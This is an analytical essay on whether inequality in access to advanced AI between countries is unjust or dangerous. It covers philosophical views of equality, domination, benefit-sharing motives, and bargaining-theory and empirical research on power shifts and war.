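One can also care about B's people without caring about the gap. On what Parfit called the priority view, a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. He compared this to people high on a mountain, who would find it just as hard to breathe if no one were lower down. Likewise, a benefit to B's people matters more because they are at 80, and it would matter just as much if A did not exist. T. M. Scanlon notes in *The Diversity of Objections to Inequality* that some calls for equality rest on how urgent the claims of the worse off are, not on the size of the gap.

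Parfit gave no formula for the extra weight, but we can illustrate it by adding the square roots of the two countries' welfare. With A at 1,000 and B at 80, the sum is about 40.6. If A shares its AI and its people lose 100 while B's gain only 40, total welfare falls by 60, but the weighted sum rises to about 41.0, so sharing is worthwhile. With these weights, a loss of 100 to A is justified as long as B gains at least 32. If A instead falls to 80 and B gains nothing, the weighted sum drops to about 17.9. Someone who holds the priority view can therefore favour sharing even when it lowers total welfare, and still see nothing good in levelling down.

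The philosopher Harry Frankfurt also denied that the gap matters in itself, but he did not give priority to the worse off at every level. In *On Inequality* (2015), he argued that what matters morally is that "each should have enough". He was writing about money, but others apply the same idea to welfare. If 70 is enough for a good life, then it was very important that AI lifted B's people from 50 to 80, and the gap of 920 does not matter in itself.

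If B's people already have enough at 80, the views have different implications. A telic egalitarian still has a reason to narrow the gap. Someone who holds the priority view still thinks a unit of benefit matters more in B than in A, about three and a half times as much with the square-root weights, though the difference shrinks as B gets richer. A follower of Frankfurt sees no special reason to do anything for B. This conclusion is hard to accept if A could raise B from 80 to 300 while giving up almost nothing. It also depends heavily on the threshold for having enough, which may rise with technology.

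The example has so far ignored inequality within A. In *What Second-Best Scenarios Reveal about Ideals of Global Justice*, Barry and Wiens describe a rich country that opens its markets to a poor one. The poor country and the rich country's elites both gain a great deal, but the rich country's poorest residents lose, and the elites block a tax that would compensate them. Something similar could happen if A let firms in B use its AI to compete for the work of A's lowest-paid people. Egalitarians who regard borders as irrelevant would have to accept the change however much A's poor lost, because it makes the world more equal. Those who give extra weight to equality within a country could reject it. On the priority view, the answer depends on how badly off each group is and how much it gains or loses.

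### Objections to the effects of inequality

In *Does Global Inequality Matter?* (2001), Charles Beitz avoided the dispute about whether inequality is bad in itself and looked for reasons to object to it that someone who is not an egalitarian could accept. He discussed poverty, humiliation, the loss of people's capacity to control their lives and govern themselves, and unfair political procedures. These are *derivative objections*, or objections to the effects of inequality rather than to the gap itself.

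Scanlon, in *Why Does Inequality Matter?* (2018), gives a similar list that includes unequal status, the control that rich people gain over the lives of others, and unfair economic and political institutions. He also objects when an agency that must provide a benefit to everyone in a group gives some members more without good reason. This objection gives B little support, because A's government doesn't normally have a duty to provide the same services to B's people as to its own. It would apply to an international body that had promised AI services to both countries and favoured A.

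Most of these arguments come from debates about inequality within one society. *Why Global Inequality Matters* (Kaya and Keba, 2011) finds that some are much weaker when applied to the whole world.

**Deprivation.** Kaya and Keba point out that the duty to help the poor comes from their suffering, and that a large gap shows only that the rich could help at little cost to themselves. If nobody in B is suffering, A's wealth creates no such duty. They find a stronger argument in evidence that inequality slows poverty reduction. The same rate of economic growth reduces poverty faster in a more equal country, and poor countries struggle to get anti-poverty measures onto the agendas of international institutions. The evidence about growth concerns inequality within countries, so the point about international agendas matters more for the gap between A and B.

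More unequal societies have more violent crime and less trust. Kaya and Keba thought it too early to conclude that global inequality causes terrorism. They also doubted that global inequality weakens social ties the way inequality within a country does, because it is unclear how much people compare their lives with those of strangers abroad.

**Humiliation.** Beitz and Scanlon both worry that people who have much less than others will feel inferior. Kaya and Keba doubt that this objection applies where no one is poor. They imagine a society in which the richest people earn $10 million a year and the poorest earn $100,000. The poorest have worse cars, but it is hard to see how their lives are humiliating unless envy counts as a moral complaint. Kaya and Keba accept that inequality often humiliates people today, but think this is mainly because unfair barriers prevent them from improving their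 lives. If B's people live comfortably at 80, the gap of 920 need not humiliate them. A rule that barred them from A's models because of their nationality might, but the humiliation would then come from the rule rather than the gap.

**Unfair procedures.** Kaya and Keba find this objection convincing at the global level. Rich countries have more votes in the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Members of the World Trade Organization have one vote each, but the United States and the European Union have dominated its agenda. Beitz argued that poor countries got bad terms on intellectual property in the Uruguay Round trade talks partly because they lacked the resources to negotiate well. A could have the same advantage over B in talks about AI, even if everyone in B had enough to live on.

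Kaya and Keba add that a fairer deal between governments may not help the people who need it. Drug companies lobbied American and European governments for the agreement on intellectual property, so strong governments don't necessarily bargain for their poorer citizens. If B's government gained more influence over the rules for AI, it might use that influence to help B's richest firms.

### Domination

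Miller rejects equality as a principle of global justice, but he still thinks a very unequal world is dangerous because it gives some countries power over others. One country could use such power to harm another. Many philosophers object to the power even if the country never uses it.

Philip Pettit gave the best-known version of this objection in *Republicanism* (1997). On his account, people are free only if nobody can interfere in their choices at will, without having to consider their interests. Being subject to such power is *domination*. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could stop him at any time. Long before Pettit, Mary Astell and Mary Wollstonecraft used similar ideas to criticise men's power over women. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies such ideas to AI.

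In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) explains how AI gives some people power over others. Those who control AI systems can affect other people's interests, change their options, and shape what they believe and want. Lazar finds this power more worrying when it has greater effects, covers more areas of life, or lets a single holder control more people. He focuses mainly on the power of companies and governments over individuals, but the same questions apply to countries.

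Suppose B's rise from 50 to 80 comes entirely from A's models, which B now uses in its hospitals, schools and tax offices. A could send B back to 50 by switching the models off, or lower if B has dismissed the people who used to do the work. Because many of B's people get their news through A's models, A could also influence their opinions without switching anything off. If A supplies a hundred other countries on the same terms, a handful of people in A hold this power over much of the world.

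Lazar thinks such power is objectionable unless someone can justify it. His objection rests on individual freedom, equal standing, and people's ability to govern themselves together. The last applies most directly to countries. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google decided that contact-tracing apps on their phones would protect privacy in a way that prevented health authorities from combining the apps with manual tracing. Lazar argues that public health authorities in democracies should have made that decision, even if the companies chose correctly.

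Giving B access does not remove the objection if A can revoke that access. B's people are better off than they were before AI, but they ran their own hospitals then, and now they have more to lose from A's displeasure. B's government may avoid criticising A, or accept bad terms in trade talks, without A making a threat. Foreign users of Mythos 5 were in a similar position in June 2026, when the US commerce secretary restored their access but kept the right to change the list of approved users.

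Generosity does not answer the objection either. If A shared so much that B's people rose to 500, the gap would fall from 920 to 500 and any complaint about poverty would disappear, but B could then lose 450 instead of 30. Lazar stresses that the relationship remains unequal whether A treats B well or badly. A's next government may also be less generous. If A instead gave B a copy of the model and the computers to run it, A could not simply take these back. B would then no longer depend on A for that model, though it might still need A for the next one.

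Parfit counts being in other people's power among the effects of inequality, so domination is an objection to what the gap leads to, not to the gap itself. A large gap in welfare need not involve domination if B has its own AI and A can't coerce B, and domination may be severe even when the gap is small. The objection still supports a claim of justice, because B's people can say that A wrongs them by holding power over them, even if the arrangement is peaceful and A profits from it.

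Critics reply that every country depends on others. A may need minerals from B, and both may need medicines from somewhere else. Lazar himself says that power is everywhere and "is not necessarily bad". If all dependence were domination, no country could be free. This is a good reason not to demand that B become self-sufficient, but it doesn't excuse one-sided dependence. If A can buy its minerals elsewhere and B has no other source of AI, B can't ignore A's wishes the way A can ignore B's.

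Critics can also reply that rules may constrain power without making it equal. An electricity company is much richer than its customers, but the law can stop it from disconnecting them on a whim. Lazar proposes a remedy of this kind, arguing that those who hold power must use it for good ends, follow fair procedures and have the authority to use it. Fair procedures include treating like cases alike, giving reasons, and letting people challenge decisions. A could remain at 1,000 and B at 80 while A gave notice before withdrawing a model and accepted the ruling of an independent court. *Digital Domination* discusses scholars who argue that algorithms can also reduce domination by removing officials' discretion. An automatic rule about access might help B in this way, but not if A could rewrite it at will.

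This reply shows that ending domination does not require equal welfare. But it is less reassuring about unequal power, because the electricity company's customers can rely on a state that is stronger than the company. B needs an institution that A cannot overrule, or some way to penalize A for breaking the rules. Both become harder to get as A's advantage grows. A gap in power can therefore be objectionable even where good rules exist, if it is large enough for A to ignore them safely.

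### Risks to future generations

Inequality may also endanger people who are not yet born. In *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, Schmidt and Juijn (2023) ask how income inequality affects human welfare over the next 50 years, the next 500 to 1,000 years, and the whole future. The best evidence is for the short term. Doubling a household's income raises its members' life satisfaction by about the same amount whether they start rich or poor, so an extra $10,000 does much more good for a poor household than for a rich one.

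Schmidt and Juijn argue that inequality may threaten the distant future by increasing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. Inequality can let rich people gain too much influence over government and weaken the trust that countries need to deal with shared threats. It may also add to climate change and political polarisation, and polarisation makes conflict more likely. They add that more equal societies may develop the values and institutions to manage dangerous technologies, including AI, before those technologies arrive.

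This argument does not rely on anyone's self-interest. Suppose the gap of 920 makes B unwilling to join an agreement on dangerous AI, which raises the chance of a catastrophe a century from now. A's present leaders will be dead by then and may have no self-interested reason to care. But they still have a strong moral reason to prevent it, and Schmidt and Juijn argue that this is true on most ethical theories. Utilitarians care about the welfare of everyone who would live in the future. Most people who think that rights limit the pursuit of good results still accept some duty to promote those results, especially when so much is at stake. Someone who rejects every egalitarian principle could accept this argument, provided the facts supported it.

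It is uncertain whether inequality causes the harms attributed to it. Schmidt and Juijn studied inequality within rich countries and call their conclusions about the distant future somewhat speculative. Much of the evidence is correlational. In the United States, for example, income inequality and polarisation in the House of Representatives have risen and fallen closely together, but polarisation may cause inequality, or something else may cause both. Schmidt and Juijn leave inequality between countries to future research, though they suggest it could make poorer countries less willing to cooperate for the sake of future generations.

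Like other arguments from common danger, this one gives B's people no special claim, and it could count against sharing. Schmidt and Juijn mention that economic growth may let more countries afford destructive technology. If sharing advanced AI had the same effect, concern for future generations would give A a reason to keep the gap.

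## Why might a holder widen access for its own sake?

A's leaders may gain by sharing their AI even if they care nothing for B's people or for anyone not yet born. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) describes several self-interested motives for *benefit sharing*, deliberate efforts to spread AI resources, access to AI systems or the money AI earns across borders. *Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) considers what the US government could gain. Each motive depends on a chain of steps from what a holder gives away to what it gets back, and usually one step is much more doubtful than the others. The motives also differ in whom they give a holder reason to share with, and how much.

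### Fewer reasons to race, sabotage or attack

Suppose two countries are competing to build the most advanced AI and one is ahead. The country behind expects to be at the other's mercy if it loses, so it may cut corners on safety, steal the leader's models or attack its data centres. If the leader guarantees it a share of the benefits, losing becomes less frightening and the country behind has less reason to do these things. The leader can then slow down and test its own systems properly.

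Some research supports the link between fear of losing and recklessness. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants who fell behind were more inclined to choose unsafe development. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled two rival states and found that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner's advantage is smaller.

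It is doubtful that a share of the benefits would remove the rival's fear. Justen distinguishes benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power much as it was, from power-sharing, which strengthens the recipient. Money might satisfy a country that mainly wants to be richer. But if the United States wanted China to stop developing its most advanced AI, China would know that the United States could later break the deal and keep the technology to itself, so it might refuse any offer that didn't include power. It might even prefer to attack American data centres first. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* therefore suggests that the United States find ways to commit itself both to sharing benefits and to respecting other countries' sovereignty.

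Sharing power can also backfire. Dennis and colleagues warn that sharing AI technology may narrow the gap between the leader and a country that had no hope of catching up. That country may then see a chance of winning and join a race it would otherwise have avoided. Sharing cash is less likely to have this effect, although a government can spend cash on chips.

This argument is a reason for a holder to give countries that could race, steal or attack whatever would make losing tolerable to them. For the United States, those countries are China and perhaps a few others, so the argument is no reason to give Niger anything.

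### Agreement on safety rules

A dangerous AI system in one country can harm many others, so most countries would be safer if they all followed common safety rules. But each has a reason not to adopt them, because the rules may hold back its AI industry and it would benefit from other countries' caution anyway. Dennis and colleagues suggest that holders offer the benefits of AI only to countries that adopt the rules. One precedent is Atoms for Peace, an American programme of the 1950s that promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to limit the danger from it.

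This works only if the benefits are worth more to a country than its freedom from the rules, and the holder can cut off a country that cheats. Justen lists several ways to keep that option or limit what the recipient can do. The holder could offer a monitored online service instead of a copy of the model. It could also offer a model that is one to three generations old or one that does only one job.

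This conflicts with the previous argument. A holder that can withdraw access at will can punish cheating, but it also dominates the recipient, and a rival won't give up its own AI programme in return for access the holder can cut off. The terms that would keep a small country to the rules therefore would not reassure a strong one.

The argument applies to any country where someone could build or run a dangerous system. Under it, each such country would receive enough to offset the burden of the rules. A country with no AI industry gives up little by joining, so it can expect to receive little.

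### Protection from harm that spreads

Holders are also vulnerable to problems that start elsewhere. Criminals can take over computers in a poorly defended country and use them to attack others, and a new disease can spread for weeks before a weak health system notices it. By sharing AI that finds software flaws or detects outbreaks, a holder protects itself as well as the recipients. The United States already shares satellite-tracking data with other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions in orbit.

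AI systems that help defenders more than attackers are harder to find. A model that finds flaws in a hospital's software for the hospital can find the same flaws for a thief. The recipients must also be able to act on what they learn. A warning of an outbreak does little good in a country without laboratories to confirm it or clinics to treat the sick.

A small, poor country can hurt a holder without meaning to, through its own weakness. This argument therefore supports widening access to the poorest countries, which other prudential arguments tend to leave out, and it can support including rivals too. But it only supports sharing defensive tools. A holder could supply every health ministry in the world with a system for detecting epidemics and still keep all the wealth that AI creates.

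### Customers, suppliers and political support

A holder that sells its AI abroad earns money, and customers who build their hospitals and businesses around it tend to keep buying. Their governments may also support the holder in other matters. US restrictions on selling AI chips to China, for example, need the cooperation of Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which are all part of the chip supply chain. Justen compares this kind of sharing to the Marshall Plan, under which the United States helped rebuild Western Europe after the Second World War and gained allies and markets for its goods.

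This argument assumes that the other country has something the holder wants and could take its business or support elsewhere. The argument is stronger when holders compete. China has made "shared benefits" one of the three principles of its Global AI Governance Initiative. In 2024 the United States pledged $100 million through its Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI. That is a modest sum for winning over the developing world, about 14 cents for each of the roughly 700 million people in extreme poverty.

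The countries that gain most are those with money, minerals, chip factories or useful votes. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* warns that sharing on these terms may reinforce American dominance without giving poorer countries much more AI or independence. This is a serious problem for anyone who supports sharing to end domination. A supplier profits from customers who can't easily leave, so it benefits from giving them access without the means to build their own systems.

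### The argument from abundance

The engineer Eric Drexler argued that a holder can afford to give away a great deal if AI makes the world far richer. His *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (2018) describes futures that nearly everyone would prefer to the present. He named them after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, who counted a change as an improvement if somebody gains and nobody loses.

When two parties divide a fixed stock of resources, one can gain only if the other loses. To see what growth changes, we need a measure of *utility*, or how much a party values what it has. Drexler assumes that utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of resources is worth the same. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 is worth as much as going from $100 million to $200 million.

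Suppose A and B each start with half of the total, and each one's utility is the natural logarithm of what it has. If the total grows by 50% and they still split it equally, each has 1.5 times what it had before and gains 0.41 in utility. If A takes 90% instead, it has 2.7 times what it had before and gains 0.99, more than twice the gain from an equal split. B is left with less than a third of what it started with, so it has a strong reason to fight.

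If the total grows a thousandfold, an equal split gives A a gain of 6.91, and taking 90% gives it 7.50, only about 9% more. Even with the remaining 10%, B would have 200 times its original resources. In Drexler's words, "greed brings risk". If a grab for 90% has any real chance of starting a war that destroys the gains, A does better to settle for a division others find reasonably fair.

Under logarithmic utility, the extra utility A gets from taking 90% is the same in both cases, about 0.59. Growth makes everything else more valuable, so A has more to lose by provoking a fight. Drexler notes in a later essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, that most people would care much more about doubling their present wealth than about doubling a vast windfall. If so, the logarithmic formula understates his case.

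Suppose a holder's resources grow 10,000-fold if its AI project succeeds, and stay the same if war, sabotage or an accident ruins it. On a natural-log scale, its gain is 9.21 if it succeeds and keeps everything, 8.52 if it succeeds and keeps half, and zero if it fails. If the chance of success without sharing is 80%, the expected gain is 0.8 × 9.21, or 7.37. Sharing half is better if it raises the chance of success above 7.37 ÷ 8.52, or about 86.5%. The holder should therefore give away half of its fortune if doing so removes about a third of the risk of failure.

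The result is very different if utility is linear, meaning each extra unit of resources is worth as much as the one before. Half the resources are then worth half as much, so the chance of success would have to double to compensate, which is impossible from a starting point of 80%. The table gives the required chance of success for other shares.

| Share given away | Chance of success needed, logarithmic utility | Chance of success needed, linear utility |
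|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80.1% | 80.8% |
| 10% | 80.9% | 88.9% |
| 50% | 86.5% | impossible |
| 90% | impossible | impossible |

A self-interested holder would give others the smallest share that makes it as safe as it wants to be. If 10% reassures everyone else as well as 50% would, the holder has no reason to give more. The others might well accept 10%, since abundance makes a small share valuable to them too. The argument therefore supports giving others a substantial share, but it supports equal shares only if they would fight over anything less.

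It also needs very large growth and a real risk of failure. If a holder has an 80% chance of success, giving away half can't leave it better off unless resources grow more than 32-fold, even if sharing removes all the risk. If resources grow 10,000-fold, a holder with more than about a 92.5% chance of success still does better to keep everything than to give away half.

Drexler adds that leaders must decide once, with the whole increase in view. A 10,000-fold increase equals about 23 successive increases of 50%. A government that looks only one step ahead would see the modest gains of the first example each time, and would be tempted to grab as much as it could.

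### Insurance before anyone knows who will lead

A country that doesn't know whether it will lead in AI has a further reason to agree to sharing. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (2018), Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn looked for policy aims that people with very different values and interests would all have more reason to support if AI far more capable than humans were on the way. One is an insurance-like scheme in which whoever gains most from AI gives some of those gains to the rest.

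They borrow an idea from Rawls, who asked what principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Governments are behind a partial veil, since nobody is sure who will build superintelligent AI, or when. Suppose two countries have equal chances of winning, and that the winner's resources grow 10,000-fold while the loser's stay the same. With logarithmic utility, the gamble is worth about 4.61 to each country, half the winner's gain of 9.21. A guaranteed 5,000-fold increase for both is worth 8.52, so both should agree in advance to share.

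Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to power. Most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. This is a reason to spread power widely enough that individuals keep some control over their lives, which a payment alone would not give them.

The scheme is attractive only while the outcome is uncertain, and governments are less uncertain than the people behind Rawls's veil, because they know which country they represent and have some idea of its chances. A country with a 10% chance of winning would value the gamble at only 0.92, so it should accept any guarantee of more than about 2.5 times its present resources, even if the winner keeps thousands of times as much. A country with no chance of winning has nothing to offer the others, because it will never have winnings to share. This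 kind of insurance is therefore an agreement among plausible winners, and the likeliest winner gets the best terms.

Bostrom and colleagues thought some places were less likely than others to produce superintelligent AI, and the United States has an estimated 75% of the computing power in the largest known clusters, which makes it easier to guess who will lead. But Drexler argues in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that no country can be justifiably confident of winning. Rivals may have secret capabilities, intelligence reports may be wrong, and nobody knows how a conflict between AI systems would turn out. If he is right, even the leader should want insurance against losing.

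### Who values resources this way?

Logarithmic utility is a reasonable assumption for individuals because it fits the evidence on household income and life satisfaction that Schmidt and Juijn cite. Some wants can also be fully satisfied, so the value of extra resources may fall even faster. A president who cares mainly about living well and staying safe should find Drexler's argument persuasive.

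Other aims are closer to linear. A company that tries to make as much money as possible may value its second trillion dollars as much as its first. Someone who wants to fill the universe with as many happy people as possible could put every additional galaxy to use. Such a holder might still give away 1% or 10% of its resources to reduce a serious risk, but it would need a much larger reduction in risk than a holder with logarithmic utility.

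States are the hardest case, because they compete for power as well as wealth. If a government cares about how strong it is compared with its rival, growth makes no difference. A country that takes 90% of the total is nine times as strong as its rival, whether the total has grown by 50% or 10,000-fold, and an equal split makes them equally strong. The conflict is worse if both governments insist on being first, because only one can be, however rich they become.

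Drexler points out that everyone could become richer without changing rank. Billionaires could stay at the top and build starships, while the poorest had only orbital spacecraft. This might suit a holder that is already first, because it could share generously and keep its rank. But because the ranking stays the same, this is an argument for unequal shares, and it offers nothing to a rival that wants to overtake the holder.

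Governments also have a better reason than vanity to care about relative power, because a much stronger neighbour can attack them. Drexler accepts that abundance "doesn't address security", but argues that advanced AI could help countries build effective defences and check that nobody is preparing to attack, so that one country's wealth need not threaten another. That may prove possible, but it is a further assumption about military technology. Without it, two states that fear each other can still fight over their shares, even if both have logarithmic utility for wealth.

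### A small amount of generosity

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn make another argument that depends less on risk. They note that if the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of it could pay everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year. If it grew 10,000-fold, the same income would cost less than 0.04% of it. A holder that cared even slightly about other people could then end poverty everywhere at little expense to itself.

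In a very rich world, they conclude, the difference between a holder giving nothing and giving 0.1% of its income matters much more than the difference between giving 0.1% and 10%. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the Greek letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity. It would include everyone, even people who could neither help nor threaten the holder. But it provides only a floor, so great inequality could remain. In the 10,000-fold example, average output per person would be more than $100 million a year, while the poorest could still be living on $40,000.

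This argument requires the holder to care at least a little about the people it helps, so it is not strictly prudential. Bostrom and colleagues also argue for including everyone on grounds of fairness. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk that it destroys humanity, so she should share the benefits if it goes well. A holder moved only by its own interests could admit that she bears the risk and still give her nothing, because she cannot force it to compensate her.

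## Does spreading AI more equally make conflict less likely?

A smaller gap in AI capabilities makes conflict less likely only under some conditions, so sharing advanced AI to reassure a rival may not prevent conflict. The risk depends on how large the gap is, how fast it is changing, and how many parties have capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. Sharing can improve one of these and worsen another. If the United States gave copies of its best model to fifty governments, it would narrow the gap between itself and them, but it would also change the balance of power overnight and give thieves fifty more places to steal the model from.

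### Why states fight when both would gain from peace

War is destructive, so there is nearly always a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon asked why rational leaders sometimes fail to agree on one. One reason is that each side knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to lie about them. In 1904, Russian leaders believed that Japan would not dare to attack them, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his country had an even chance of winning. Japan could not correct the mistake, because the Russians would not have believed a boast and explaining the war plan would have ruined it.

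Fearon's other main reason is the *commitment problem*, in which a deal would benefit both sides but fails because one side couldn't be trusted to keep it later. Suppose country A is about to finish an advanced AI that will make it much stronger than country B. The two countries have 1 unit to divide each year for ten years, and either can start a war. Each side loses 1 unit by fighting, and the winner takes everything from then on. B has a 50% chance of winning a war this year, but only 10% from next year.

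If B attacks now, it can expect half of the ten units minus 1 for the cost of war, or 4 units. If it waits, it can get at most the one unit available this year. Next year A could fight for the remaining nine units with a 90% chance of winning, which would be worth 7.1 to A after the cost of war. A won't settle for less than that, so B can get at most 1.9 from then on. Peace is therefore worth at most 2.9 to B, less than the 4 it expects from war, so B attacks.

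Yet a binding agreement that gave B a fixed share of each year's unit, between 40% and 60%, would be at least as good as war for both countries, because A can also expect only 4 from a war this year. A would be willing to promise B half. But B knows that next year A will do better by breaking the promise.

Fearon stresses that when a declining state attacks, it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, rather than a later attack by that rival. Neither country misunderstands the other, so better communication would not help unless it gave the rising state a way to bind itself. Fearon's main example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany's leaders more willing to risk war, but not that it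 caused the First World War by itself.

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition for such wars. They happen when the amount the rising state could secure by force grows, from one period to the next, by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting. In the example, war is worth 4 to A this year and 7.1 next year. That rise of 3.1 is larger than the combined losses of 2.

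### A large gap and a fast-growing gap

A large gap in power need not lead to war if it is stable. If B had always had a 10% chance of winning, its losses from fighting would cancel out its expected gains. A could keep the peace while giving B nothing, and would never have reason to give B more than 20%. The result would be peaceful but very unequal, and B might have a strong case that it was unjust.

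A large gap can also open peacefully if it opens slowly. Suppose B's chance of winning falls by four percentage points a year, from 50% now to 14% in the tenth year. If A lets B have all of this year's unit, B can still expect 3.14 from a war started next year. Peace is therefore worth at least 4.14 to B, slightly more than the 4 it could get by attacking now. The balance of power ends up almost as lopsided as in the original example, but B never gains by starting a war.

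A could also prevent the attack by sharing its AI. If it shares enough that B's chance of winning falls only to 45%, B can count on at least 4.05 from peace. If B's chance will fall below about 22%, no peaceful arrangement is good enough for B. Between those figures, the result depends on who bargains better. A therefore has to prevent a sudden collapse in B's position, but it doesn't have to make B its permanent equal.

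States have made this kind of bargain before. In the European balance of power, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too, which Fearon interprets as a way to remove the rivals' reason to start a preventive war. Chadefaux goes further with a model in which shifts in power lead to war only when negotiating over the sources of that power is impossible or too burdensome.

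A country could easily lose too much by sharing advanced AI to avoid a conflict. It can't reliably get back a copy of its model once it hands one over, and the recipient may use its new strength to demand more. Finland faced this problem in 1939, when the Soviet Union asked for some small islands near Leningrad. The Finns refused partly because they expected Stalin to use the islands to press for further concessions, and the two countries fought a destructive war.

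Gradual sharing may avoid this problem. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which one state makes a long series of concessions and war never breaks out, as long as each concession shifts the balance of power only a little. A single concession that shifts it a lot can lead to war. A holder of advanced AI could therefore share older models or limited computing power first and add more in small steps. This would be harder with a new model whose abilities arrive all at once.

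The more destructive a war would be, the larger the shift in power needed to cause it. Powell considers very patient states and a war that destroys a fraction *d* of whatever they are fighting over. The declining state attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war would destroy 20% of the prize, a fall of more than 25 percentage points is enough. If war would destroy half of it, the threshold is 100 points, so no fall is large enough.

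This is some comfort for countries with nuclear weapons, since an all-out war between them would destroy far more than half of what they value. But a country that is falling behind could instead attack a few data centres and hope that its rival does not escalate. That attack would destroy much less, so a smaller shift in power could make it seem worthwhile.

### Are equals more likely to fight?

The political scientist A. F. K. Organski argued in 1958 that war is most likely when a dissatisfied state catches up with the dominant one. His power transition theory contradicts the common belief that a balance of power keeps the peace because nobody attacks an equal. According to the theory, a much weaker state knows it would lose, and a much stronger one can usually get what it wants without fighting. When two states are about equally strong, each can hope to win, and the winner is hardest to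 predict.

Equality can also be expensive to maintain. Powell points out that states may fight if deterring each other forever would cost more than a war that removed the threat. Suppose A and B remain equally strong for all ten years, but each must spend 0.3 units a year on weapons. Peace is then worth only 2 to each, while a war now is still worth 4 if the winner can disarm afterwards.

The statistical evidence mostly suggests that states of nearly equal power are more likely to go to war with each other, though the effect is not large or certain. In *Dangerous Dyads*, Bremer (1992) examined which pairs of states were most likely to go to war between 1816 and 1965. Pairs in which one state was overwhelmingly stronger were less likely to do so than the rest. But when Bremer considered all the factors together, this one ranked fifth out of six, behind whether the two states shared a border,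 whether they were allies, how advanced their economies were and whether they were democracies.

Later research has tried to separate equality from the speed of change. In his MIT master's thesis, *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War*, Fogg (2009) analyzed more than 571,000 observations covering nearly every pair of states from 1821 to 2001. He found that a faster shift in relative power made war more likely, and that considering both equality and speed explained more wars. The rising state usually did not provoke the war, which fits Fearon's account of the declining state's motives.

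The case against parity has also weakened. *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* (2017) points out that the relative strength of neighbouring states rarely changes much, so those that were equal when they became states tend to stay equal. Parity could therefore be blamed for conflicts that arise from other problems new states face, such as unsettled borders. Once the study accounted for how states had entered the international system, the link between parity and military disputes from 1816 to 2001 disappeared. It found no link between parity and war in the same period.

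The evidence about expected changes in power is more directly relevant to advanced AI. Preventive war depends on what leaders expect, which figures for current strength don't measure, so *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) uses a statistical model to predict each state's future power. When one state's predicted chance of winning a later war against another went up, the other state became more likely to start a war against it.

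On this evidence, a holder of advanced AI has more reason to worry about a sudden change in the gap than about its size. The studies give little support to the idea that making countries equally powerful would by itself keep the peace. But they measure power mainly by population, industry and armed forces. Their findings apply to AI only if a lead in AI changes military strength in a similar way, and none of the studies covers a period when that had happened.

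### Does one dominant state keep the peace?

If equality is dangerous, the safest arrangement might be for one holder of advanced AI to stay far ahead of the rest. The closest precedent is the period after the Cold War, when the United States had no military equal. William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that such a world is peaceful because no state can hope to displace the leader, and the leader can settle disputes among the others.

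In *Unrest Assured*, Monteiro disputed the view that a world with a single great power is more peaceful. He counted each year once for every great power, so a year with eight great powers counts as eight "great-power years". He found that a single great power spent a much larger share of its time at war than great powers did when there were several.

| | Several great powers, 1816–1945 | Two great powers, 1946–1989 | One great power, 1990–2011 |
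|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power years | 791 | 88 | 22 |
| Of which at war | 143 (18%) | 14 (16%) | 13 (59%) |
| Wars involving a great power | 33 | 3 | 4 |

Monteiro accepts that a war between great powers is impossible when there is only one, but he is concerned about weaker countries. During the Cold War, a small state that quarrelled with one superpower could often turn to the other for protection. After 1989 it had no other superpower to turn to. Some small states that distrusted the United States could try to build up their own forces, which gave the United States a reason to attack them before they succeeded.

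Wohlforth (2012) replied that Monteiro had found "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He argued that the result is the opposite if measured by the number of wars worldwide, the number of people killed, or a person's chance of dying in organised violence. By those measures, the period since 1990 was the most peaceful since the modern system of states took shape in the seventeenth century. He noted that counterinsurgency in Iraq and Afghanistan accounted for well over 90% of the casualties and costs of America's wars since 1990, and doubted that the distribution of power between states explained those long wars.

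Wohlforth's measure is better for judging how dangerous the world is, because Monteiro's percentage for the last period describes one country over 22 years. But Monteiro's figures help show who is at risk when one state dominates. The four wars were in Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq, and the United States did not fight another nuclear power in any of them. Wohlforth also concedes that peace among major powers depended on the United States choosing to provide security in important regions, as well as on its dominance. Both wrote before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, which showed again that a major power may attack a neighbour that the leading state has not promised to defend.

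A single dominant holder of advanced AI might therefore prevent a war between great powers and still leave small countries open to attack. Its rise could also provoke a war. American dominance began when the Soviet Union declined and broke up without a great-power war. A country that pulled ahead through AI would be a rising power whose rivals could anticipate its dominance, which is when preventive war is most tempting.

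### Inequality between groups and civil war

Research on civil war gives more support to the idea that inequality causes violence. "Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War" (Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch, 2011) combined maps of where ethnic groups live with estimates of local economic output. It found that in very unequal countries, groups much poorer or much richer than the national average were more likely to fight the government than groups near the average. Poor groups may resent being left behind, while rich ones may resent paying for everyone else.

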